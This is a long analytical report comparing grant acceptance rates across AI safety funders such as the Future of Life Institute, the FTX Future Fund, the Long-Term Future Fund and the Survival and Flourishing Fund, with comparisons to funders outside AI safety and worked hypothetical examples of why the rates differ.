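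About half of the 75 or so invited applicants therefore succeeded. The success rate among those who submitted a full proposal was probably higher, because some withdrew between the two stages. Open Philanthropy, which followed the process closely, thought the withdrawals included strong proposals from leading institutions.

FLI may have contributed to this by pushing budgets down. It had advertised project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000, but then told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to win. Open Philanthropy spoke to several applicants who were considering withdrawing, and suspected that the long proposal, the modest funding and the pressure to keep budgets low made applying seem less worthwhile.

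The same pressure affects the funded share, because the $100 million comes from the rough first-stage budgets, which applicants submitted before FLI gave this advice. The average first-stage request was about $333,000, and the average grant was about $189,000. Winners may have caused some of that gap by lowering their requests after FLI's advice.

The number of finalists also depended partly on expected funding. Before choosing them, FLI asked Open Philanthropy roughly how much it might contribute, so that it could decide how many applicants to invite. A different budget could therefore have changed whether an applicant near the cut-off reached the second stage.

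Open Philanthropy eventually added $1,186,000. Its staff had concluded that FLI would have to reject some promising proposals if it had only $6 million, and that the extra money would fund every proposal the review panel considered strongest. At the average grant size, the contribution paid for about six of the 37 grants, so without it the acceptance rate would have been about 10%.

Part of the problem was that FLI had to pay out Musk's money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years, while many applicants wanted one- or two-year grants. Funding any of these made it essentially impossible to use the whole $6 million. A good short project could have missed out on funding while money for the third year remained unspent. Open Philanthropy's money helped, and many applicants agreed to spread their projects over a longer period.

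Open Philanthropy also found significantly fewer very strong proposals in the first stage than it had expected from FLI's summary of its reviewers' opinions. FLI was raising money from Open Philanthropy at the time, so it had a reason to describe the applications favourably. Open Philanthropy was still impressed by the overall quality and contributed after reading the proposals itself.

FLI's later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives the total awarded as $6.5 million, about half a million dollars less than Tegmark's figure, without explaining the difference. Some awards may have shrunk or fallen through after the announcement. Using the lower total reduces the funded share from 7% to 6.5%.

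The Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) second round was much smaller. According to its *2018 Annual Report* (2019), 181 teams requested $47 million, and FLI awarded $2 million to 10 projects. FLI had narrowed the subject to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do as wide a range of tasks as people can. Conn (2018), in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*, lists the ten grants, which ranged from $78,289 to $276,000.

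The narrower subject may explain why 40% fewer teams applied than in 2015. Funding fell further, by about 70%, while the average grant stayed close to $200,000, so FLI could make only about a quarter as many grants and the acceptance rate fell by more than half. The share of requested money that FLI granted fell less, from about 7% to 4.3%, because the average request also fell, to about $260,000, which was closer to the average grant.

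### The FTX Future Fund's open call

The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched in February 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Its interests included AI, pandemics, economic growth and the governance of space. On 28 February it opened a three-week call for applications with an easy form and a list of project ideas, and promoted it on Twitter.

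*Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) reports that the fund received over 1,700 applications and accepted 69, or 4%. The summary gives the total granted as about $26 million and the detailed section gives $27 million, so the average grant was between $377,000 and $391,000.

The fund also published success rates by the score its first reviewers gave, which is rare among AI safety funders.

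| First reviewer's score out of 10 | Applications (calculated) | Funded | Grants (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | over 1,700 | 4% | 69 |
| 4 or more ("some plausibility") | about 730 | 9% | about 66 |
| 6 or more (worth fairly close consideration) | about 340 | 18% | about 61 |

Nearly nine in ten grants went to the fifth of applicants who scored 6 or more, and who had about a one-in-five chance of funding. The other 1,360 or so applications produced about eight grants, a success rate below 1%. Almost no applicants therefore had odds close to the overall acceptance rate of 4%.

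The 9% rate is probably the most comparable to the Long-Term Future Fund's (LTFF's) 23.7% for May 2023 to March 2024, which excludes desk rejections. It is still much lower, though one LTFF manager later thought the Future Fund had set a lower bar for funding than the LTFF.

Beckstead and colleagues attributed the low acceptance rate mostly to the applications. A large majority were not very focused on the fund's goals, and staff could reject them quickly. Many others seemed to have been forced to fit one of its areas of interest, or were too vague about what the applicant would do. The fund wrote that the acceptance rate for applications squarely within its interests was much higher than 4%, but gave no figure.

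It had also hoped to attract technology founders from outside its usual circles, but mostly did not. The applications it liked came largely from people who already worked in its areas of interest or belonged to the effective altruism community. A commenter on the update objected that three weeks was too short for outsiders with full-time jobs to develop a fundable idea. Another, who had connections to both effective altruism and cryptocurrency, had not heard of the fund until mid-April, after the deadline. The call may have missed many of the people it was meant to reach. If so, the 4% is weak evidence of how they would have done.

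The fund did not publish the total requested, but a few applicants' requests would have made up most of it. Some asked for tens or hundreds of millions of dollars because the fund had encouraged "massively scalable" projects, though it meant projects that could start small and grow. If ten applicants had asked for $50 million each, $27 million would have covered only about 5% of their requests, without counting the other 1,690 applications.

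The count of 69 was also provisional, as at least two applications that the fund was excited about were still pending further details. Accepting another ten applications would have raised the rate only to 4.6%.

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 and the Future Fund closed, so some successful applicants may never have received all their money.

### Three routes to the same money

Besides running its open call, the FTX Future Fund gave more than 100 people, called regrantors, budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each to spend on projects they found themselves. Its staff also made grants and investments without an open call. The fund reported the results of all three routes up to mid-June 2022.

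| | Regrantors | Open call | Staff-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants and investments | 168 | 69 | 25 |
| Total | $31 million | $27 million | $73 million |
| Average (calculated) | $185,000 | $391,000 | $2.9 million |
| Smaller than $50,000 | 110 | 6 | 3 |
| For AI | 60 ($11 million) | 15 ($5 million) | 1 ($5 million) |
| AI share of grants (calculated) | 36% | 22% | 4% |

Only the open call has an acceptance rate, and it accounted for about a quarter of the grants and a fifth of the money. Dividing all 262 grants by the 1,700 applications gives 15%, nearly four times the call's actual rate. Anyone working only from the fund's public grant list and application count could easily make this mistake.

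The route mattered even more for AI, where regrantors made 60 of the fund's 76 grants, including many of the more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 to university students for summer research and study. An AI safety researcher who needed a small grant was probably better off knowing a regrantor than filling in the form. But the fund did not publish the regrantors' names, and commenters who defended this thought a public list would swamp regrantors with requests and make the system easy to exploit.

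Regrantors must also have turned people down, but mostly in private conversations that no one counted. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by June. The fund screened their proposals mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually approved them within 72 hours. If the fund had published an approval rate for these proposals, it would probably have been very high, because a regrantor had already done most of the selection. Like the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 73%, that rate would have been hard to compare with the open call's 4%.

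The routes could overlap. The fund named Manifold Markets among its interesting open-call applicants but listed its $1 million investment in the company under regranting. If it did not also count Manifold as an accepted open-call application, the 4% acceptance rate excludes at least one applicant that received funding.

Staff preferred regranting, which took less than half as much of their time per dollar as the open call. The open call took about twice as much time as they had hoped, much of it spent debating borderline cases. The fund decided not to run another in the following months because of the staff time and the kind of projects the call attracted, though it still judged the returns reasonable.

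### OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants

OpenAI offered $10 million for outside research on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its announcement, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, named former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as a partner. Universities, non-profits and individual researchers could request $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs.

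The programme was open to people who had never worked on alignment. OpenAI asked for short applications, expected "a lot" of them, and let one person take part in several. The deadline was 18 February 2024, and OpenAI promised replies within four weeks. An easy form, a well-known funder and no experience requirement are all likely to attract many applications, as they did for the Future Fund.

None of OpenAI's pages for the call gives the number of applications or awards, so the acceptance rate is unknown from these sources. The $10 million budget would pay for 100 awards at the minimum grant of $100,000, or five at the maximum. Even with 100 awards, OpenAI could match the LTFF's 19.3% acceptance rate only if it received no more than about 520 applications. With as many applications as the Future Fund received, the rate would be below 6%.

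Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, the team behind the programme, in May 2024 and moved the remaining members to other research. This was about two months after applicants were due to hear back, so anyone with a one-year grant would have had most of the work still to do. Recipients were supposed to send quarterly updates and join a shared chat group with OpenAI researchers, who also planned to hold office hours. OpenAI had hoped to continue the graduate fellowship if the first year went well, but no second round of Fast Grants appears to have opened.

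OpenAI has since supported outside researchers in other ways, contributing to the Alignment Project and launching a pilot Safety Fellowship in 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*, the fellowship provides a stipend, computing resources and mentorship from September 2026 to February 2027. A place in a fixed cohort is quite different from a grant for a project that the applicant designs and runs, so acceptance rates for the two programmes would not be directly comparable.

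### ACX Grants

ACX Grants is a general grant programme run by Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. The blog's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports 654 applications and 42 grants, an acceptance rate of 6.4%. Alexander planned to withdraw two of the grants if the recipients did not confirm by 1 November that they still wanted the money. Withdrawing both would lower the rate to 6.1%.

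The public list has 39 grants totaling $1.65 million, with an average of about $42,000 and a median of $45,000. Alexander left out a few projects whose recipients wanted them kept secret. The list includes air purifiers for schools ($150,000), kidney donation, screwworm control and a telemedicine service in Congo.

Four of the listed grants are clearly for AI safety:

| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
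|---|---|---|
| Greg Sadler | AI safety policy work in Australia | $65,000 |
| Bengusu Ozcan | Explaining scenarios for AGI to European Union policymakers | $30,000 |
| Adam Morris | Training language models to report honestly how they make decisions | $15,000 |
| Aaron Silverbook | Generating about 5,000 novels in which AI behaves well, for possible use as training data | $5,000 |

These four grants add up to $115,000, or 7% of the money on the list. A fifth grant, $50,000 to David Rozado for research on political bias in language models, could also count, bringing the share to 10%. Alexander did not say how many of the 654 applications were about AI safety, so the 6.4% success rate can't be split by subject. Four grants would be a success rate of 8% if 50 of the applications were about AI safety, but under 3% if 150 were.

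Alexander wrote that many of the rejected ideas were great. He said he turned good ideas down because the evaluators could not examine them deeply enough to feel comfortable, there were complicated conflicts of interest, there was not enough money, or the ideas did not suit the programme's approach to grantmaking. He also said that a few applicants had "LLM psychosis", meaning delusions that develop through conversations with a chatbot. He did not say how many applications he rejected for each reason.

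About 100 people who offered to help evaluate applications never received any, because no application clearly matched their expertise, so more volunteers would not necessarily have solved the evaluation problem. The programme also missed some donations because Alexander lacked the time to keep checking the form for funding offers, and he apologised to the people who had offered money after he stopped. At the average grant size, another $420,000 would have paid for ten more grants and raised the acceptance rate to about 8%.

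Conflicts of interest did not always lead to a refusal. Two recipients, Misha Gurevich and Nuño Sempere, were evaluators for the programme, and an outside funder partly funded each of their $50,000 grants. The total on the list therefore includes some money from outside the programme. The list may also leave out applicants who found funding later, because Alexander was still trying to interest venture capitalists in a few more projects.

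The AI evaluators included Oliver Habryka, who has also evaluated applications for the LTFF and Lightspeed Grants, and Jake Mendel of Coefficient Giving. A researcher who applies to several of these funders may therefore have the same person assess the project more than once. If each funder accepts 10% of applications and decides independently, a researcher who applies to three of them has a 27% chance of at least one grant. Shared evaluators probably lower that chance.

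## Why acceptance rates differ between funders

Acceptance rates in AI safety range from about 4%, at the FTX Future Fund's open call, to about 73%, at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Two funders with very different rates may be equally selective, because they count different things, consider different applicants and make grants of different sizes.

Four programmes outside AI safety help to show whether these rates are unusual. Zhang reports that EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund accepted 111 of 685 applications between May 2022 and March 2024. *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund*, which Zhang posted as Linch (2024), reports that the fund of that name, which supports community building, accepted 49 of 266. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) reports 12 grants from nearly 500 applications. One of the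 consortium's members says there were more than 500 applications in Global Challenges Foundation's *Call for proposals to reduce nuclear risks* (2026), but the rate is about 2.4% either way. The European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research, supported 421 of 4,807 proposals for its 2026 Starting Grants, according to UKRO's *The ERC announces the winners of its 2026 Starting Grant competition* (2026).

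A dash in the table means no figure appears to be public. "≤" marks an upper limit, usually because the funder gave only a minimum number of applications. The "after screening" column leaves out desk rejections or their closest equivalent. The last column includes some money that funders had recommended but not yet paid.

| Funder and period | Unit counted | Applications | Accepted | Rate, all applications | Rate after screening | Money requested | Money granted |
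|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund, January 2022 to April 2023 | applications | – | – | 37.4% | 50.0% | – | $13.0 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund, May 2023 to March 2024 | applications | 825 | 159 | 19.3% | 23.7% | – | $6.29 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | proposals evaluated | about 120 | 88 | – | about 73% | – | $34.33 million |
| Lightspeed Grants, 2023 | requests | about 600 | 95 | about 16% | – | about $150 million (default) | $9.62 million |
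| Open Philanthropy, community building, 2021 to 2022 | short project descriptions | 94 | 25 | 27% | 36% | – | over $5 million |
| Alignment Project, 2025 | expressions of interest | over 800 | 60 | ≤7.5% | – | – | unclear (fund of £27 million) |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants, Phase 1 | applications | over 300 | 20 | ≤6.7% | – | – | ≤£4 million |
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | short summaries | about 300 | 37 | about 12% | – | about $100 million | $6.5–7 million |
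| Future of Life Institute, 2018 | teams | 181 | 10 | 5.5% | – | $47 million | $2 million |
| FTX Future Fund open call, 2022 | applications | over 1,700 | 69 | ≤4.1% | about 9% | – | $26–27 million |
| ACX Grants, 2025 | applications | 654 | 42 | 6.4% | – | – | $1.65 million for 39 grants |
| *Outside AI safety* | | | | | | | |
| Animal Welfare Fund, May 2022 to March 2024 | applications | 685 | 111 | 16.2% | 27.1% | – | $7.08 million |
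| Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, June 2023 to March 2024 | applications | 266 | 49 | 18.4% | 28.3% | – | $1.70 million |
| Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, 2025 | concept notes | about 500 | 12 | about 2.4% | – | – | $5.44 million |
| ERC Starting Grants, 2026 | proposals | 4,807 | 421 | 8.8% | – | – | €705 million |

Funders outside AI safety also have low acceptance rates. The nuclear consortium has the lowest rate in the table, and the ERC's rate is close to those of ACX Grants and the Alignment Project. EA Funds accepted a slightly larger share of all applications to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) than to its funds for animal welfare and community building.

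### Screening before the count

Including or excluding desk rejections can by itself change how funders rank by acceptance rate. Among the three EA Funds programmes, the LTFF has the highest rate when desk rejections are included (19.3%) and the lowest when they are excluded (23.7%). It desk-rejected 18.5% of its applications, compared with 35% at the Infrastructure Fund and 40% at the Animal Welfare Fund. The three funds' figures also cover different periods, so none of these small gaps is good evidence that one fund was stricter than another.

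SFF's 73% acceptance rate leaves out nearly everyone who failed to win a Speculation Grant. Its rate among all applicants could match the LTFF's 19.3%, but only if SFF received about 456 applications and excluded about 336 of them, or nearly three in four, for lacking a Speculation Grant.

It is fairer to compare SFF's 73% with the success rates of applicants who passed the first stage elsewhere.

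| Call | Applications that passed the first stage | Share of those funded |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | unknown | about 73% |
| Alignment Project | ≤13% | 59% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | about 25% | about 49% |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | ≤27% | 24% |
| FTX Future Fund, first score of 6 or more | about 20% | 18% |

The highest of these rates is about four times the lowest, while SFF's 73% is 18 times the FTX Future Fund's overall rate. But the stages are not equivalent, because a score of 6 at the FTX Future Fund was only one reviewer's early opinion, while an applicant with a Speculation Grant has already persuaded someone to fund the project.

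### Eligibility and advertising

Some differences in acceptance rates come from eligibility rules. Strict rules can raise a funder's acceptance rate while excluding good projects, because the people they keep out never count as rejections. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, turned away individuals without a charitable sponsor. It also required companies applying to its 2026 round to be incorporated already and have a bank account, and it could normally fund companies only in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada or Australia.

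SFF also lets its recommenders invite organisations to apply. Invited organisations presumably have better odds than applicants who saw the call on social media.

The nuclear consortium's first call was much more open. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Call for Proposals* (2025) invited individual researchers with no institution, people new to nuclear policy and applicants from any country. It also welcomed multiple submissions from the same person or institution. The FTX Future Fund also sought applicants outside its usual circles. Each call drew hundreds of applications or more and accepted fewer than 5% of them.

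Wide advertising can succeed even if the acceptance rate is low afterwards, as the LTFF's experience showed. If a funder used to receive 20 good applications out of 50 and now receives 30 out of 150, its acceptance rate may fall from 40% to 20% while it funds ten more good projects.

The ERC changed the eligibility rules for its 2027 Starting Grants and published application counts from before and after, which is rare among funders. The previous call was open to researchers two to seven years past their PhD, and the new one is open to anyone up to ten years past it. Applications rose by 60%, to 7,710. Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60% as Projected Success Rate Falls* (2026), a summary of a report in *Nature*, gives a projected success rate of 4.8%, down from 8.8%.

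Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026) reports that the budget also fell, from €705 million to €594 million, enough for 373 grants instead of 421. The reduction in grants alone would have lowered the rate to 7.8%, while the increase in applications alone would have lowered it to 5.5%. Most of the fall therefore comes from the extra applications, though the wider eligibility window may explain only some of them.

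### Form length

The published cases don't closely fit the explanation that short forms lower acceptance rates by attracting weak applications. If short forms had this effect, calls that use them should have many applications and low acceptance rates.

| Call | First form | Applications | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | 300 to 500 words, a CV and a rough budget | about 300 | about 12% |
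| Open Philanthropy, community building | under 750 words | 94 | 27% |
| Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, 2025 | up to 1,000 words and a form on activities and timeline | about 500 | about 2.4% |
| Lightspeed Grants, 2023 | one to two hours | about 600 | about 16% |
| FTX Future Fund, 2022 | described as easy | over 1,700 | ≤4.1% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | long | unknown (about 120 evaluated) | about 73% of those evaluated |

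Open Philanthropy's community-building call had a short form but drew only 94 applications in about a year. The nuclear consortium asked for more writing than the Future of Life Institute did, received more applications and accepted a much smaller share of them. These calls also differed in subject, publicity and the amount of money on offer, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of application length. Open Philanthropy's 2025 technical call, which used a 300-word expression of interest, would be useful to include if the funder published the number of applications.

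SFF's organisers say they use a long application form because low-effort applications would otherwise compete with serious ones for attention. *SFF is very suboptimal* argues that the form is exceptionally long, wastes applicants' time and stops some promising projects from applying. A commenter used to the US National Institutes of Health, where applications can run to more than 100 pages, found SFF's form much easier, though it had many near-duplicate questions. Length may therefore put off independent researchers and new organisations more than university staff, who are used to long forms.

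Both sides could be right, and we can't tell from the acceptance rate. Suppose a short form attracts 240 weak applications and 60 good ones, and the funder accepts all the good ones.

| Hypothetical form | Weak applications | Good applications | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 240 | 60 | 20% |
| Long, deters half the weak and a quarter of the good | 120 | 45 | 27% |
| Long, deters half of each | 120 | 30 | 20% |
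| Long, deters a quarter of the weak and half the good | 180 | 30 | 14% |

In the second row, the acceptance rate rises, but the funder loses 15 good projects. In the third, it loses 30 and the rate doesn't change. SFF could find out which row is closest to the truth by surveying people who started the form and gave up, or by giving some applicants a shorter form.

Long forms also take up applicants' time, including that of the many who get nothing. If Lightspeed's 600 requests took one to two hours each, applicants spent about 6 to 13 hours for every grant the round made. With a form that took ten times as long, they would spend more time per grant even if the funder accepted every application. A two-stage process is a reasonable compromise, since most rejected applicants complete only the short first form.

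The nuclear consortium added structure to the application for its second round. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026) replaced the single 1,000-word note with separate questions, whose strict word limits add up to about 1,100 words. The consortium also cut its focus areas from five to three, listed the kinds of work it usually doesn't prioritise, and asked institutions to be "reasonable" about how many applications they sent. It expected to announce decisions in late 2026 or early 2027. If it publishes another count, comparing the two rounds will test these changes better than comparing unrelated funders, although the second call also offered larger grants.

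The requirements in an application form can matter as much as its length. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, compare a project on AI-driven news in a little-studied language with one on a widely used English-language system. The second applicant already has data and early results, so a panel could reasonably consider that project more feasible. The first applicant might need a year of paid work before being able to compete. Researchers in that position may never apply, in which case acceptance rates don't count them.

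### AI-written applications

A long form discourages low-effort applications only if it takes effort to complete. Language models reduce that effort, and Maria Leptin, president of the European Research Council, has said that they help applicants write and format proposals much faster.

The ERC's figures are consistent with AI having increased applications, but don't prove that it did. The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026) reports that applications for Advanced Grants, which support established researchers, rose 37% between 2024 and 2026. Applications for Synergy Grants, which support small teams, rose 34% in 2026 alone. The new window for Starting Grants can't explain either increase. However, applications from outside the European Union have also grown, and Research POP says the surge is hard to attribute to any single factor.

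AI may also change what applicants propose. *ШІ ДОПОМАГАЄ ГОТУВАТИ ГРАНТОВІ ЗАЯВКИ, АЛЕ ЗВУЖУЄ РОЗМАЇТТЯ НАУКОВИХ ІДЕЙ* (Коваленко, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Times Higher Education article, describes a study of about 6,000 applications to two US federal science funders and 131,000 funded grants from 2021 to 2025. Applications with more AI-generated text were closer in meaning to previously funded projects. If more proposals resemble past successes, reviewers may find it harder to reject weak ones quickly.

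Funders have started using AI to handle the volume of applications, which also affects how applications are counted. *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that a publicly funded UK cybersecurity call used AI to reject half its applications before anyone had read them. After a backlash, CRANE, the body behind the call, said it would reassess them all (*Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed*, Times Higher Education, 2026). If a funder rejected half its applications this way and excluded them as desk rejections, its acceptance rate would be double the rate for all applications.

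No AI safety funder appears to have published the share of its applications that AI wrote. The number of SFF proposals reaching evaluation rose by two thirds in 2026 despite the long application form, but these proposals had already passed the Speculation Grant gate. Zvi, who evaluated proposals in that round, found "much better funding opportunities" than before, so low-effort applications probably don't explain all of the growth.

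### Budgets and grant sizes

If two funders receive identical applications and grant the same total amount, the one that makes larger grants will accept fewer applications, because the acceptance rate equals the money granted per application divided by the average grant.

| Call (calculated) | Money granted per application | Average grant | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightspeed Grants, 2023 | about $16,000 | $101,000 | about 16% |
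| FTX Future Fund open call, 2022 | ≤$15,900 | $377,000–391,000 | ≤4.1% |
| Animal Welfare Fund, 2022 to 2024 | $10,300 | $64,000 | 16.2% |
| Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, 2025 | about $10,900 | $453,000 | about 2.4% |

Lightspeed and the FTX Future Fund had almost the same amount of money per application, but the FTX Future Fund's average grant was nearly four times as large, so its acceptance rate was about a quarter of Lightspeed's. The contrast between the Animal Welfare Fund and the nuclear consortium is even greater. If the consortium had made only grants of $50,000, the smallest request it allowed, its $5.44 million would have paid for 108 of them and its acceptance rate would have been about 22%. Those grants might not have achieved as much, since some projects can't start on a tenth of their budget.

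Partial grants raise the rate for the same reason. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) list for 2025, 18 of the 88 recommended grants are below $100,000, the minimum OpenAI set for its Fast Grants. With that minimum, SFF would have recommended 70 of these grants and accepted about 58% of the proposals it evaluated, unless it had raised some of the smaller grants to $100,000.

SFF's flexible budget also helped applicants. If SFF had spent only $20 million, the top of its estimate, and kept the same average grant, it could have funded about 51 proposals, or 43%. But the S-process would probably have shrunk many grants as well as removing some, so the rate would have been between 43% and 73%. The ERC has less room to increase its spending, so its rate drops almost automatically when applications rise.

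### Counting one project several times

Researchers often apply to several funders, so adding up the funders' application totals doesn't show how many AI safety projects sought money. Some duplicates don't require a second form, such as the applications that the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) copied into Lightcone Commons. The LTFF could also pass an application to the Transformative AI Fund after deciding not to fund it, so one project could count as a rejection at one fund and an acceptance at another.

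Suppose three funders, A, B and C, receive 100, 80 and 60 applications, and each accepts 20%.

| Where the project applied (hypothetical) | Projects | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| One funder only | 80 | 80 |
| A and B | 20 | 40 |
| A and C | 10 | 20 |
| B and C | 5 | 10 |
| All three | 30 | 90 |
| Total | 145 | 240 |

The funders received 240 applications from 145 projects. If each project needed $100,000 and requested the full amount in every application, requests would total $24 million, but the projects would need only $14.5 million.

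Funders A, B and C made 20, 16 and 12 grants, or 48 in total. If each grant went to a different project, 33% of projects received money. If B and C funded only projects that A also funded, 20 projects received money, or 14%. Each funder's acceptance rate is 20% in both cases. To calculate the share of projects that received money from at least one funder, a researcher would need to match applicants' names across all three, but funders seldom publish the names of people they reject.

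Several funders can also support the same project. Members of the nuclear consortium each choose which projects to support and issue their own grant agreements. The announcement of its 12 projects lists at least 34 separate contributions, ten of them from Longview Philanthropy. Counting the grants in each member's records and dividing by the 500 applications would give an acceptance rate of about 7%, nearly three times the real rate of 2.4%.

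## Whether low acceptance rates show a shortage of money

When hundreds of people apply for AI safety funding and most get nothing, good work is probably going undone, and several funders' experience supports this inference. Lightspeed Grants covered about 6% of the money applicants normally sought, and Oliver Habryka thought the round had too little money for the grants he already judged good enough. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) accepted a much smaller share of applications after it ran low on money. When outside donors added to the budget of the Future of Life Institute's first round, the institute funded more of the proposals it already had, which suggests that the remaining proposals were not all weak.

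The opposing view is that most rejected applications are weak or unsuitable. The FTX Future Fund blamed its 4% acceptance rate mainly on applications that had little to do with its goals. Outside AI safety, The Robertson Trust, a UK charitable funder, reported in *Relaunching our Large Grants* (2026) that more AI-generated applications and lower quality had reduced its success rate. But the trust also said that rising demand had put pressure on its budget, so a funder can have both too many weak applications and too little money.

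### Three invented funders

An acceptance rate can't settle the question, because it leaves out how many applications were good enough to fund.

| Hypothetical funder | Applications | Above the funding bar | Funded | Acceptance rate | Good projects left unfunded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 100 | 40 | 4% | 60 |
| B | 1,000 | 40 | 40 | 4% | 0 |
| C | 200 | 60 | 60 | 30% | 0 |

A and B have the same acceptance rate, but only A is short of money. If both budgets doubled, A could fund 40 more good projects, while B would have to lower its bar or save the money. C accepts 30% of applications and, like B, has no good projects left to fund. But a high acceptance rate doesn't guarantee this. If 150 of C's applications had been above its bar, C would still have accepted 30% and left 90 good projects unfunded.

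The FTX Future Fund appears to have had both a low acceptance rate and a low bar. A manager of the LTFF wrote that the Future Fund accepted about 4% of applications in 2022, although its bar was, if anything, substantially lower than the LTFF's in 2023, when the LTFF accepted about 21.5%. This is one person's judgment, and nobody appears to have scored both sets of applications on the same scale. It is plausible because the Future Fund was spending quickly and had committed about $131 million within four months of its launch.

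Counting the applications above the bar doesn't fully solve the problem either, because funders move their bars. If A raised its bar until only 40 applications passed, its figures would match B's, but the same 60 projects would still lack money. Measuring a shortage therefore requires a bar that stays fixed when the budget changes.

### What the LTFF would have funded with more money

The LTFF made roughly this measurement in August 2023. Its managers score applications from −5 to +5, and the fund accepts those whose average score passes a threshold. Caleb Parikh, one of the managers, ranked the previous six months' applications by score and calculated how far down the list the fund could go with different budgets. The first three columns below come from the LTFF's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like*. The last column applies each budget to the 825 applications the fund received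 from May 2023 to March 2024, using the average recommended grant of about $39,600.

| Budget for six months | Threshold | When the fund used it | Acceptance rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | above 2.9 | never; roughly the money it then had or expected | about 6% |
| $5 million | 2.5 | November 2022 to July 2023 | about 28% |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | before November 2022 | about 42% |
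| $10 million | below 2.0 | never | about 56% |

The fund recommended about $3.4 million per six months in that period and accepted 19.3% of applications. With $5 million instead, it could have made about 70 more grants over the eleven months without going below the threshold it had used that spring. That shortage is substantial, but the fund would still have rejected more than seven in ten applications, so by that threshold most of its rejections were not due to a lack of money.

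These rough estimates assume that applications after August resembled earlier ones, and they rely on scores that the managers warned were imprecise except near the threshold. The $10 million row is therefore the least reliable.

The managers also invented sample grants for each budget by blending real applications. With $5 million, the fund might have paid $75,000 for a recent machine learning graduate to work with a senior researcher on safety evaluations. With $7.5 million, it might have given $85,000 to a computer scientist whose previous grant had produced no substantial results. With $10 million, it might have paid $2,000 for a student to present a paper that the managers didn't consider particularly impactful. Some donors might want to fund the first of these grants but not the last.

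In November 2023, the fund described ten fictionalised applications that it had narrowly rejected for lack of money, with budgets totalling $467,000. One requested $100,000 to finish a PhD, and another requested $7,000 for four months of research on how AI models learn social norms. The managers said these were among the most promising applications they had turned down. The managers regularly offered applicants less than they had requested, but a 20% cut often made a grant unattractive to someone with other options.

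In November 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund published nine more examples, totalling $566,000. They included both narrow acceptances and narrow rejections, but the fund didn't say which were which. A commenter asked for the decisions, since without them readers can't tell what the fund had been unable to afford.

These examples are better evidence of a shortage than the acceptance rate is, because they show what another donation would probably fund. But all three sets appeared in appeals for donations, and the later two don't include the number of other applications that came equally close.

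### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's simulation

After its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) simulated what its recommenders would have done with another $5 million or $15 million. The software reused the recommenders' curves for the applicants. It also reused Jaan Tallinn's curves for the recommenders, but these covered only the first $5 million of extra money, so it divided the other $10 million in proportion to his existing preferences. SFF published an addition only if it was at least $100,000 or 10% of the organisation's request.

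| Calculated from the published list | $5 million more | $15 million more |
|---|---|---|
| Entries receiving more money | 50 | 55 |
| Total listed | $4.85 million | $14.22 million |
| Average addition | $97,000 | $259,000 |

Tripling the extra money added only five entries. Many of the additions were top-ups for proposals that already had a recommendation. Only about 32 proposals had received no recommendation in the main round, so at least 18 or so of the 50 entries must have been top-ups. The largest addition in the $5 million simulation was $780,000 for SecureBio, which already had a large recommendation. A shortage of money at SFF would therefore mainly make grants smaller and would barely lower the acceptance rate.

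The simulation doesn't show how valuable the additional grants would be. The software keeps allocating money as long as a recommender assigns some value to the next dollar, even if that value is far below that of earlier grants. Publishing the value of the last dollar at each budget would help, because a steep drop would suggest that the best opportunities already had funding.

The curves may also misstate what recommenders think, as *SFF is very suboptimal* found in 2026, or they may be out of date. The $15 million simulation gave another $220,000 to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation. Zvi, one of the 2025 recommenders, later listed it as needing no more money for now, because it had raised enough from private donors and its SFF grant.

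Some recommenders also raise money for their own organisations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares among its 2025 recommenders. Both lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which would have received $30,000 in the smaller simulation and $160,000 in the larger one. According to Zvi's account of the 2021 round, recommenders could not fund organisations with which they had a conflict of interest. If that rule still applied in 2025, neither directed money to the institute. But people who regularly have to raise money may be quicker to believe that their field needs more of it.

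### From too much money to too little

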